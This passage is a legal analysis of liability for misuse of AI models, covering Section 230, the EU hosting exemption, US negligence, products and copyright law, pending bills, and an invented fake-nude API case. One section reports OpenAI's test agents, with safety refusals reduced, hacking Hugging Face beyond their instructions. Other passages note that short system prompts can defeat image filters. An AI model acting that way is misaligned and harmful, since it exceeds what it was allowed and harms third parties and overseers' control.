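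The immunity is also hard to combine with a First Amendment defense. A company using Section 230 has to say that the output is someone else's information, but to claim free-speech protection for itself, it would want to say that the output is its own expression. Defendants can argue both in the alternative, but Crowell & Moring warn that a company generating new content may get neither protection. In August 2026 a California judge held that the feeds of Meta and other platforms were not the platforms' own protected speech, but the ruling is on appeal and did not concern Section 230. In *Section 230*, a guide for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect the First Amendment to protect services less fully than the immunity does.

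Later cases have not settled whether the immunity covers a model's output. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's Bard chatbot generated false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage.

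Two disputes about xAI's Grok are closer to the companion app. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit filed in California by three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a state law against AI tools that undress people in pictures. On 4 September a federal court refused to suspend the law during the case. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the court on the public interest and on xAI's delay in suing, neither of which depends on who created the images.

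### The European hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives narrower protection. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for "information provided by a recipient of the service" that it stores at that person's request, provided it does not know of the illegal content or acts quickly once it does. In a claim for damages, it also loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. This is closer to the Chinese safe harbour than to Section 230, under which ignoring a complaint normally does not affect immunity.

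The EU exemption is broader in one respect, because it can cover copyright claims and criminal liability. EU law also forbids governments from requiring hosting services to monitor everything they store.

The exemption covers information "provided by" a user. Prompts clearly qualify, and so do files that a developer uploads for fine-tuning, but it is less clear that generated text does. Under the Act's preamble, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself, including anything developed under the service's editorial responsibility. A model provider could argue that nobody at the company edits the generated text, but it still has to explain how a user provided text that the user had never seen.

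Immunity for hosting is also hard to apply to an API because hosting means storing information at the customer's request, whereas an API mainly generates an answer and sends it back. Logs that the model provider keeps to look for abuse don't fit that description well either, since it keeps them for its own purposes.

In 2026 the Munich Regional Court treated generated text as a company's own, as the Hamburg court had done with Grok. It issued a temporary injunction against Google after AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court distinguished the summaries from ordinary search results because they contained claims that did not appear in the linked sources. As in the Grok case, one company supplied both the model and the product, but the ruling makes it hard to argue that the user provided the text.

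### The invented case under both rules

Suppose first that the five-person firm, the model provider and the victims are all in the United States, and the losses are again €2 million. The firm has no immunity, because it wrote the system prompt that asked for the images. But Section 230 protects websites from most civil claims over the images that end users post there, so the victims cannot easily turn to those websites for the money that the firm lacks.

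If a court accepted the neutral-tool argument, the model provider would have the same protection as those websites. It would owe nothing, except on claims within the exceptions, such as copyright, even if it had ignored a complaint when losses stood at €1.2 million. The victims would share the firm's €200,000. Following Bouck, a court would more likely find that the provider has no immunity because its model generated the pictures. The victims would still have to show that American law makes the provider liable.

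In Germany, the Digital Services Act would protect the model provider less, even on the most generous reading. If the images counted as stored information provided by the firm, the exemption could cover the €1.2 million lost before the complaint, provided that no earlier warning had made the abuse apparent, but not the remaining €800,000. If the exemption does not apply at all, which is more likely, the provider could owe the €1.28 million that product liability and fault law together might produce. The exemption would therefore save the provider at most €480,000, and only if it could argue convincingly that the firm, rather than the provider, made the images.

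## When does American law make a supplier pay for a customer's misuse?

In the United States, a supplier usually has to pay for a customer's misuse only if it was careless in a way that courts recognise, sold something defective, or knowingly helped. A model provider without immunity could face a claim on any of these grounds. They belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Judges have made most of this law, and it varies by state. Copyright has its own federal rules.

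No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a model provider must pay for an API customer's misuse. The best guidance comes from older cases about cars, valves and banks, and from one ruling about Google and a companion app.

### Proving negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), by a Yale law professor, describes negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A victim could have trouble proving each of its elements: duty, breach and causation.

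Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care to the people it might hurt. Courts recognise a duty to avoid causing emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan says, for example, that a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent because its developer was careless has no claim under existing negligence law. This limit is a serious obstacle for the victims of fake nudes, whose losses are mostly distress, humiliation and missed work.

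To prove a breach, the victim has to show that a reasonably careful company would have done more. Evidence might include a skipped test, a weak filter or an unanswered complaint. In Raine v. OpenAI, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who used ChatGPT, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so it could launch a day before Google. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly. The jury can also consider what a better filter would have cost and which lawful uses it would have blocked, so a provider is not careless merely because a better filter was possible.

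Even when the model plainly generated the picture, causation is hard to prove because the victim must show that she would not have been harmed if the provider had been careful. If the provider skipped a test, she has to show that the test would have revealed the weakness and that the provider would then have fixed it or held the model back. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. API logs can also help the victim because they may show which prompts produced which picture, a record she would not have if the model had been downloaded.

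The provider will also argue that its customer's crime broke the chain of causation. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, rejects this argument if the defendant's conduct was careless because such a crime was likely. In United States v. Stevens (2008), for example, the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. A provider that builds filters to stop fake nudes would struggle to claim that it did not expect requests for them.

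### Why car dealers don't check driving licences

However, foreseeable misuse does not always create a duty. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. Some buyers will obviously drive badly, but selling cars is an ordinary and useful business. The Restatement warns against routinely letting juries decide whether a shop should have screened a customer, and discusses gun shops in the same passage.

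Judges may rule that a supplier owes no duty because liability would burden the whole community, including honest customers. That reasoning helps a model provider, since most developers build harmless products and would find background checks slow and intrusive.

Unlike a car dealer, who has no control over the car once the buyer drives away, an API provider handles every request and can cut the customer off at any time. A court could reasonably decide that a provider need not investigate customers when they sign up but must respond to clear signs of abuse later.

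A court is also less likely to protect a seller that has been warned about a particular buyer. Under negligent entrustment, a person who supplies something dangerous can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will probably misuse it. A model provider that reopens an account it had closed for making fake nudes might fall under this rule.

### Is API access a product?

A victim could avoid some of these difficulties by suing under products liability law. A company that sells a defective product can be liable to bystanders as well as buyers, and under the stricter versions of the rule, the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless.

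States use two main tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, and whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In California, once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in her harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible and affordable. A victim could argue that blocking nude pictures of real people by default is such a design.

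The plaintiff must first show that API access is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods, plus things such as electricity when companies distribute them in a similar way. A model provider can argue that it sells a service, because the customer never receives a copy of the model and the provider can change it at any time. But API access is rather like electricity, which is also generated centrally on demand and sold by the unit.

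Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product, whereas a California trial judge held in 2023 that social media platforms are not. The EU's new directive lists software as a product, so victims there will not face this uncertainty once it applies.

Even if API access counts as a product, products liability covers only some of a provider's failings. Suppose an automatic filter flags an abusive account and an employee ignores the warning. The model and the filter worked, so it is hard to call either defective. Negligence law fits this case better because it covers the company's conduct as a whole.

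The consumer test also works badly for people who never bought the product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company whose fertiliser they said had gone into the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim that the product was defective, because they had not shown that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same logic, a model that makes fake nudes would not be defective if the developer using it expected it to make them. The risk-benefit test is fairer to a woman shown in those images, because the jury can count the harm to her.

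### The rule for component suppliers

A model provider whose model is only one part of an app has a further defence. In O'Neil v. Crane (2012), the family of a former sailor who died of an asbestos-related cancer sued companies that made pumps and valves for warships. The asbestos that harmed him came from parts and insulation made by other companies. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is generally not liable, under strict liability or negligence, for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination.

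The court ruled as it did partly because it doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknowable dangers of every product that somebody might use with its own. Ramakrishnan stresses this reason and thinks the concern may be even greater for foundation models because people can combine them with almost anything.

As with the EU's component defence, liability would depend largely on how hard the developer had to work to get round the model's safeguards. Unlike the valve makers, who did not supply the asbestos that made the sailor ill, the model's provider supplies the system that generates the harmful picture.

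Ordinary technical support should not count as substantial participation. A Florida federal court held that designing car seats with the carmaker was not enough to count as substantial participation. Helping a customer tune an abusive prompt would be much riskier.

### Google's part in Garcia

The first major American ruling on a supplier's liability for a chatbot app came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

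In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage the court had to assume that her allegations were true. It held that the app was a product for her claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas its characters expressed. It also found that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

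Google had not released the app, but the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, and Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built there too. Google later supplied the cloud computing and specialised chips that ran the app. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehire the founders.

Garcia's first theory was that Google had supplied a defective component. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court held that these allegations were sufficient, but said it would not have been enough for the start-up to use technology similar to what Google had published. A typical API provider is more involved than Google in one way, since its model generates every reply, but it may have had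 nothing to do with the app's design.

Her second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing, which required her to show that Google actually knew of it and gave substantial help. Under the precedents the court cited, a bank may have actual knowledge if its own investigators have looked into an account, but not if it merely overlooks suspicious transactions. The court inferred Google's knowledge from internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Google or the start-up might have fixed those problems afterwards. His criticism is persuasive, because Google could have known that LaMDA was risky without knowing that another company's later app was defective.

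To argue that it had not given substantial help, Google relied on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an attack by Islamic State, which had used their platforms just as everyone else did. The Florida court distinguished Google's services because Google had tailored them to the start-up's needs. In a brief supporting Google's request for an early appeal, the industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) argued that providing cloud services should not be enough for liability under Taamneh. An API provider's position is closer to Twitter's when a developer signs up online and gets much the same service as every other customer, and closer to Google's when the provider builds a custom model for a large client.

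Google disputed the ruling, saying it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and four related ones before any jury tested the allegations or any appeals court reviewed the legal theories. Other courts may follow the order but do not have to. The case also did not involve misuse in the usual sense, because nobody accused the start-up of breaking Google's terms.

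### Negligence or strict liability?

With so few precedents, scholars disagree about what the rule should be. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, arguing that a foundation model has too many uses for its developer to foresee every misuse, and that many of its benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits, it would withhold useful functions along with dangerous ones. Negligence avoids this because a court can ask whether offering the function was justified.

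Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at teaching people to code that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the money. Strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, although its model only taught well. In another example, a university gets a copy of a model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, but not the original developer unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

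The coding tutor is a convincing example, because no sensible safeguard would stop a model from teaching programming. The university example is less helpful to an API provider, because the university had its own copy of the model. A provider that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data and test the result.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways to help victims. Developers would have a duty to take care that their AI agents don't do anything that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. And if a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer carelessness without further evidence. But he accepts that judges may need to dismiss many claims early, and he leaves open how far liability for misuse should go, so victims would get a flexible rule without much certainty about whether it covers them. He does not think liability is enough on its own,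 partly because it can discourage companies from studying their models' risks.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, favours strict liability for advanced AI, and Ramakrishnan sets out his argument in order to answer it. In Weil's view, courts in negligence cases consider whether a company took reasonable precautions while doing something, not whether it should have done it at all. Some dangerous behaviour emerges in AI models in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so the victim can't point to a missing precaution and the developer escapes liability. Even when a developer skipped a test, the victim may be unable to prove that the test would have helped, because nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

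Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be negligent. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find that an AI model is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts have also often relaxed the rules of causation when victims as a group could not otherwise prove their cases.

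This shows that negligence covers more than Weil suggests. But if a model was reasonable to release and its developer took every sensible precaution, a person injured by it must bear the loss herself under negligence. Strict liability would make the developer pay. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the developer can spread the cost among its customers.

Weil also responds to the worry about lost benefits by proposing that governments subsidise useful AI development. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular request. If a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could be used in an attack, a developer facing strict liability still gains by refusing. The objection seems right, since a subsidy for each useful answer would be very hard to run.

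This disagreement matters less for ordinary misuse. Strict liability usually rests on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts have generally refused to apply that rule to companies that only sell dangerous things, including guns, and under the latest Restatement it cannot apply to an activity in common use. Designing a new pathogen might qualify as abnormally dangerous, but editing a photograph would not, even though people can use photo editing to make fake nudes.

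Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, would limit liability much further. As Ramakrishnan summarises his position, liability should arise only from applications built to meet particular customers' needs, not from the base models beneath them. The argument for this is that a base model has no particular purpose until someone builds it into a product, so the builder decides what risks to take.

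Ramakrishnan calls complete protection for developers indefensible. The steel mill comparison supports him. A mill has no control over a knife once it has sold the steel, but a model provider decides which requests its model should refuse and, through an API, keeps running the model for as long as the customer pays. Ng's position makes more sense for a developer that cannot withdraw a model once it has released it for anyone to download.

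### Copyright after Cox v. Sony

Copyright law has long had its own rules on liability for someone else's infringement. A company can be liable for *contributory* infringement because it helped, or for *vicarious* infringement because it profited directly from infringement that it had the right and ability to stop. Both require that someone else infringed. Whoever makes the unlawful copy is liable for *direct* infringement, even if they didn't know it was unlawful.

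On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory copyright claims much harder to win. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider whose subscribers shared music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning Of Contributory Liability In Copyright Cases* (Maslonka, 2026) explains that a tailored service is one with no substantial lawful use.

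Before *Cox v. Sony*, a company that knew about infringement and materially contributed to it could be liable. The majority seemingly rejected that standard, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), from the intellectual property lawyers' association AIPLA, says she would have kept other routes to liability open.

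Suppose a developer uses an image API to sell pictures of a famous cartoon character, and the copyright owner complains to the model provider. Before Cox, a provider that ignored the complaint ran some risk of contributory liability. Now it can answer that its model has many lawful uses and that it never encouraged the copying. The developer would be in a worse position if it advertised the pictures, because advertising infringement is a classic form of inducement. The Hangzhou platform, which promoted its users' Ultraman add-ons on its home page, might have lost even under the Cox rule.

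Vicarious liability is now probably the greater danger for a model provider. The Supreme Court did not review the vicarious claim against Cox, because an appeals court had already rejected it. The appeals court reasoned that Cox did not profit directly from infringement, since subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. An API provider usually charges by the amount of use, so it earns money from each infringing picture, and it can close the customer's account.

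The Cox decision also does not help a provider that is itself a direct infringer. Cox only carried files its subscribers chose to share, but a model provider's own servers generate the picture. The provider would argue that the person who requested the picture made the copy, as a customer does at a self-service photocopier. That argument is stronger when the prompt names a copyrighted character than when the model produces the character unasked.

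### When a company's own agents do the harm

Unlike the suppliers in the cases so far, OpenAI has no customer to blame for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI admitted its own models were responsible. The company was running them in an internal test with their safety refusals reduced. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack within the test, but not to break into another company's servers.

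The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on a California statute in force since January. The statute bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

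The statute may not be enough for the nonprofit to win, because the computer-crime law covers only someone who "knowingly" accesses a system. OpenAI could say nobody there knew about the attack while it was happening. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. But the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

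California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI separately on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order to change the company's practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

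These suits will not resolve who pays for a customer's misuse. The ban on defendants blaming an autonomous AI would do little to help the victim of an abusive app, because the provider would blame the developer instead. Products liability is also little help with an internal test, because the company has not sold or distributed anything.

A suit filed in San Francisco in April is closer to customer misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a woman's allegation that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. The *Complaint* (2026) says OpenAI designed the model "to never say no". Like the victim of a fake nude, she says someone else's use of a model harmed her. But OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, so the court will not have to consider a downstream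 developer.

### The invented case under American law

Suppose the five-person firm, the model provider and the victims are all in California, the provider has no immunity, and no special statute on fake nudes applies. The firm is liable for the full €2 million because it deliberately invaded the victims' privacy, but it has only €200,000.

In a negligence claim, the victims would have difficulty showing that the provider owed them a duty of care, because their losses are mainly emotional and financial and courts are reluctant to make sellers screen their customers. If the judge finds no duty, the provider owes nothing in negligence, even if its safeguards were poor. The victims would then share the firm's €200,000.

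The victims would do better if an employee of the provider had read the first complaint, when losses stood at €1.2 million, and left the account open. The provider would then have actual knowledge, which it would not get from an unread filter warning. It could still argue, as Twitter did, that it gave the firm only the same service as everyone else. That argument is weaker here because the provider's model made the unlawful pictures, while Twitter carried messages. If the court found that the provider had aided the firm, the provider could owe the remaining €800,000, and the victims would recover €1 million in total.

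After Cox, a victim would find it harder to bring a copyright claim over her own photograph. The provider did not induce the copying, so she would have to argue that it infringed directly or vicariously. The award might also be small, because few people register their selfies, and only owners who registered their work in time can get preset statutory damages.

The result could change if the court adopted the wider duty Ramakrishnan proposes. The provider would then have to take reasonable care that its model did not make such pictures, because a person who made them for a client would be invading the women's privacy. If a few sentences in a system prompt could defeat the safeguards, a jury could well find the provider careless.

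California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as lost income and the cost of therapy, but only for its own share of the rest. Suppose €600,000 of the losses are economic, and the jury puts the provider's share of the fault at a quarter. The provider would owe

€600,000 + (¼ × €1,400,000) = €950,000.

The victims could recover up to €1.15 million, including the firm's €200,000. In some other states, a careless company cannot reduce its share by blaming the deliberate wrongdoer it should have guarded against, so the provider could owe the whole €2 million.

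## Should legislatures shield model developers or expose them?

American courts have left so many questions about liability open that legislators could still decide most of them by statute, but the proposals conflict. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct. Six months later, senators from both parties called for these developers to face civil and criminal liability.

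None of the federal bills that would divide liability between model providers and their customers appears to have passed. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law on 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act covers people who publish intimate images without consent and the platforms that host them, but not the company whose model made the images.

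In most of these proposals, "developer" means the company that makes the model. A downstream developer is usually a "deployer" or an "operator", though it can become a developer too if it changes the model enough.

### The White House framework

On 20 March, the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations to Congress. One is that states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", as paraphrased in Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The framework is nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*), so it cannot decide a lawsuit unless Congress acts on it.

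Read broadly, the recommendation would end most state-law claims against a model provider over a customer's misuse. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that states would keep the power to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers, which include negligence law. The word "penalize" is also ambiguous, because a fine is a penalty but compensation for a victim normally isn't. The Institute for Security and Technology reads the recommendation as a bar on liability in general, while the law firm Alston & Bird finds it unclear how far the White House meant to displace state law. Congress would have to choose between the broad and narrow readings, because they give opposite results in an ordinary negligence suit.

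Rules about a model's design are also hard to distinguish from rules about somebody else's conduct. Suppose a state requires every image model to block nude pictures of real people. A provider that releases a model without the filter has broken the law before anyone misuses it, so this looks like a design rule. If the statute instead lets a woman sue the provider only after somebody has made such a picture of her, the missing filter is the same, but the provider could argue that the state is penalising it for what its customer did.

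The Institute for Security and Technology cites California's SB 243 as an easier case. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and an operator without one has failed in its own duty, whatever its users did. A duty to keep monitoring a product, or to adapt its safeguards as its use changes, would be easier to attack as liability for users' conduct. The institute expects states to respond by writing narrower rules. This would be especially unfortunate for APIs, because their providers can keep monitoring them.

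The White House also wants to protect any use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, asks whether this would stop states from requiring models to refuse harmful prompts.

A more workable test would be whether the provider could have complied regardless of what its customers did. A provider can install a filter, answer complaints and close accounts without controlling anybody else, but it cannot guarantee that no customer will ever make a fake nude. Congress could bar states from requiring that guarantee and leave their other rules in place.

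### The case for a shield

A model provider runs one service for the whole country and knows little about what most of its customers do with it. Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has drafted a federal statute that describes a growing patchwork of state rules on how companies design, train, test and release models. He thinks the patchwork is especially hard on start-ups and open-source developers. The Institute for Security and Technology also accepts the long-standing principle that companies are not liable for what others do with a lawfully marketed product.

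These are good reasons for a single national rule, but that rule could create a duty as easily as an immunity. A provider's ignorance about most customers is no reason to protect it when it knows that a particular one is misusing its model. A broad shield would cover a provider whose employee read a victim's complaint and left the account open.

Ball's own draft avoids this problem. It would stop states from prescribing how a company trains its model but preserve their common law, consumer protection law and criminal law, so a court could still award damages after an injury. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is similar. Mollenkamp reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the key phrase, laws "targeting the development of AI models".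 That phrase might cover a state statute written specifically for AI companies, but it doesn't obviously cover an ordinary negligence suit.

The AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is mainly about when the government may stop a model. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that officials could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage. An abusive app would never come close to that threshold, which also does not determine who pays a victim.

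The draft's effect on state law could matter more to her, because most of her claims come from state law. The Next Web reports that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Prison for hacking

The push to expose developers to liability followed this year's break-ins by AI agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that an AI agent is a product. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Most of the other Republicans on the panel stayed closer to President Trump's view that regulation could help China catch up. Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Murphy, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing.

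The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and set different standards for operators and developers, as 葉 reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

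"Should have known" describes negligence, a lower standard than the recklessness Hawley had spoken of. After this year's incidents, hardly any maker of an advanced agent could deny knowing that its agent can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That test is sensible in a claim for damages but harsh in a criminal trial, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

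The senators do have a gap to fill, because current law requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, as saying he would not look to that law for a charge over these incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. But a company can know that its model is able to break into computers without knowing when it is doing so.

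A customer who orders an agent to hack somebody already has the necessary intent. The model provider usually doesn't, so the new bill would add most to the provider's liability.

Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, would go further and make AI developers strictly liable. The administration prefers the law as it stands. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Relying on liability for safety is awkward when the administration is also asking Congress to restrict state law, which supplies most of that liability. Making developers liable for malfunctions and customers liable for misuse could reconcile the two positions. But Eastland points out that a model's behaviour depends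 on both the company that made it and whoever deploys it.

### Product liability for everything else

The broadest of these bills is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law, so a victim would no longer have to persuade a state court that software is a product. A victim could sue a developer for designing the system badly, for not warning of its dangers, for breaking an explicit promise about it, or under strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

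A deployer could be liable for misusing the system or modifying it without authorisation, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Dismissal would be reasonable for a shop that sells a defective chatbot in good faith but perverse for a firm that caused the harm on purpose, and a court would probably try to avoid reading the rule to protect such a firm.

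The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. States could still give victims stronger protection.

The AI LEAD Act's sponsors mainly argue that if companies do not pay for their decisions, "society is left to pay" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *One Pager AI LEAD Act*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, makes a more specific argument in a model state bill. The bill would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, because they are the ones able to test and safeguard the models, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. It would also let courts impose joint and several liability on the companies in the chain.

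The usual objection to holding providers liable, which the White House shares, is that their liability would be open-ended because people can misuse a general-purpose model in endless ways. This objection is strong against a rule that makes the provider pay for every misuse, but weaker if the victim must first show that the model was defective, because a provider with good safeguards could then win. However, Congress and the states have little experience deciding what makes a language model defective, so providers would face some expensive uncertainty in the first few years.

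Other proposals spread liability in less detail:

- A draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- A Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
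- Florida's attorney general proposed criminal liability in September for companies with practical control over a chatbot's design, training, deployment or safety settings, as Nair, in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, explains. That could include both the model provider and the app's maker.

Two narrower measures target a defence without deciding who is liable. Hawley's 2023 bill would have denied Section 230 immunity to generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). California already bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but a model provider can still blame its customer.

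### A shield with conditions

A compromise between these positions is to protect a company from liability if it meets a standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies earn through outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that doesn't fear lawsuits can be fully open about its practices, which would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from studying their models' risks. The company would also know in advance what it has to do.

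In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would shield AI developers from civil liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. The professional would remain responsible for using it carefully. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports that developers would have to publish their model's design specifications. At state level, MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds some bills that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others with safe harbours for companies that follow guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency.

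If the standard is too weak, the victim bears the loss. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance on identifying and managing risks, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a model with a poor filter. Published specifications may help a doctor judge how far to trust a tool, but they don't help a woman when an app she has never heard of makes a fake nude image of her.

A conditional shield would be easier to defend if the standard included specific tests, such as whether a short system prompt can defeat the filter, and if the protection ended once the provider knew about a particular customer's abuse. A jury then couldn't second-guess a filter that met the standard, but the provider could still be held liable for ignoring a complaint.

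### The invented case under each proposal

In the California version of the case, if an employee of the provider read the first complaint and did nothing, the victims might collect €1 million of their €2 million in losses under current law. That sum would consist of the firm's €200,000 and the €800,000 lost after the complaint.

Even then, the provider would probably owe nothing under state law if Congress enacted the White House's recommendation in its broad form. The victims could argue that the provider itself did wrong by knowingly helping the firm, but if that argument failed, they would share €200,000. Ball's draft and the narrow reading of the White House's recommendation would both leave the €1 million claim intact.

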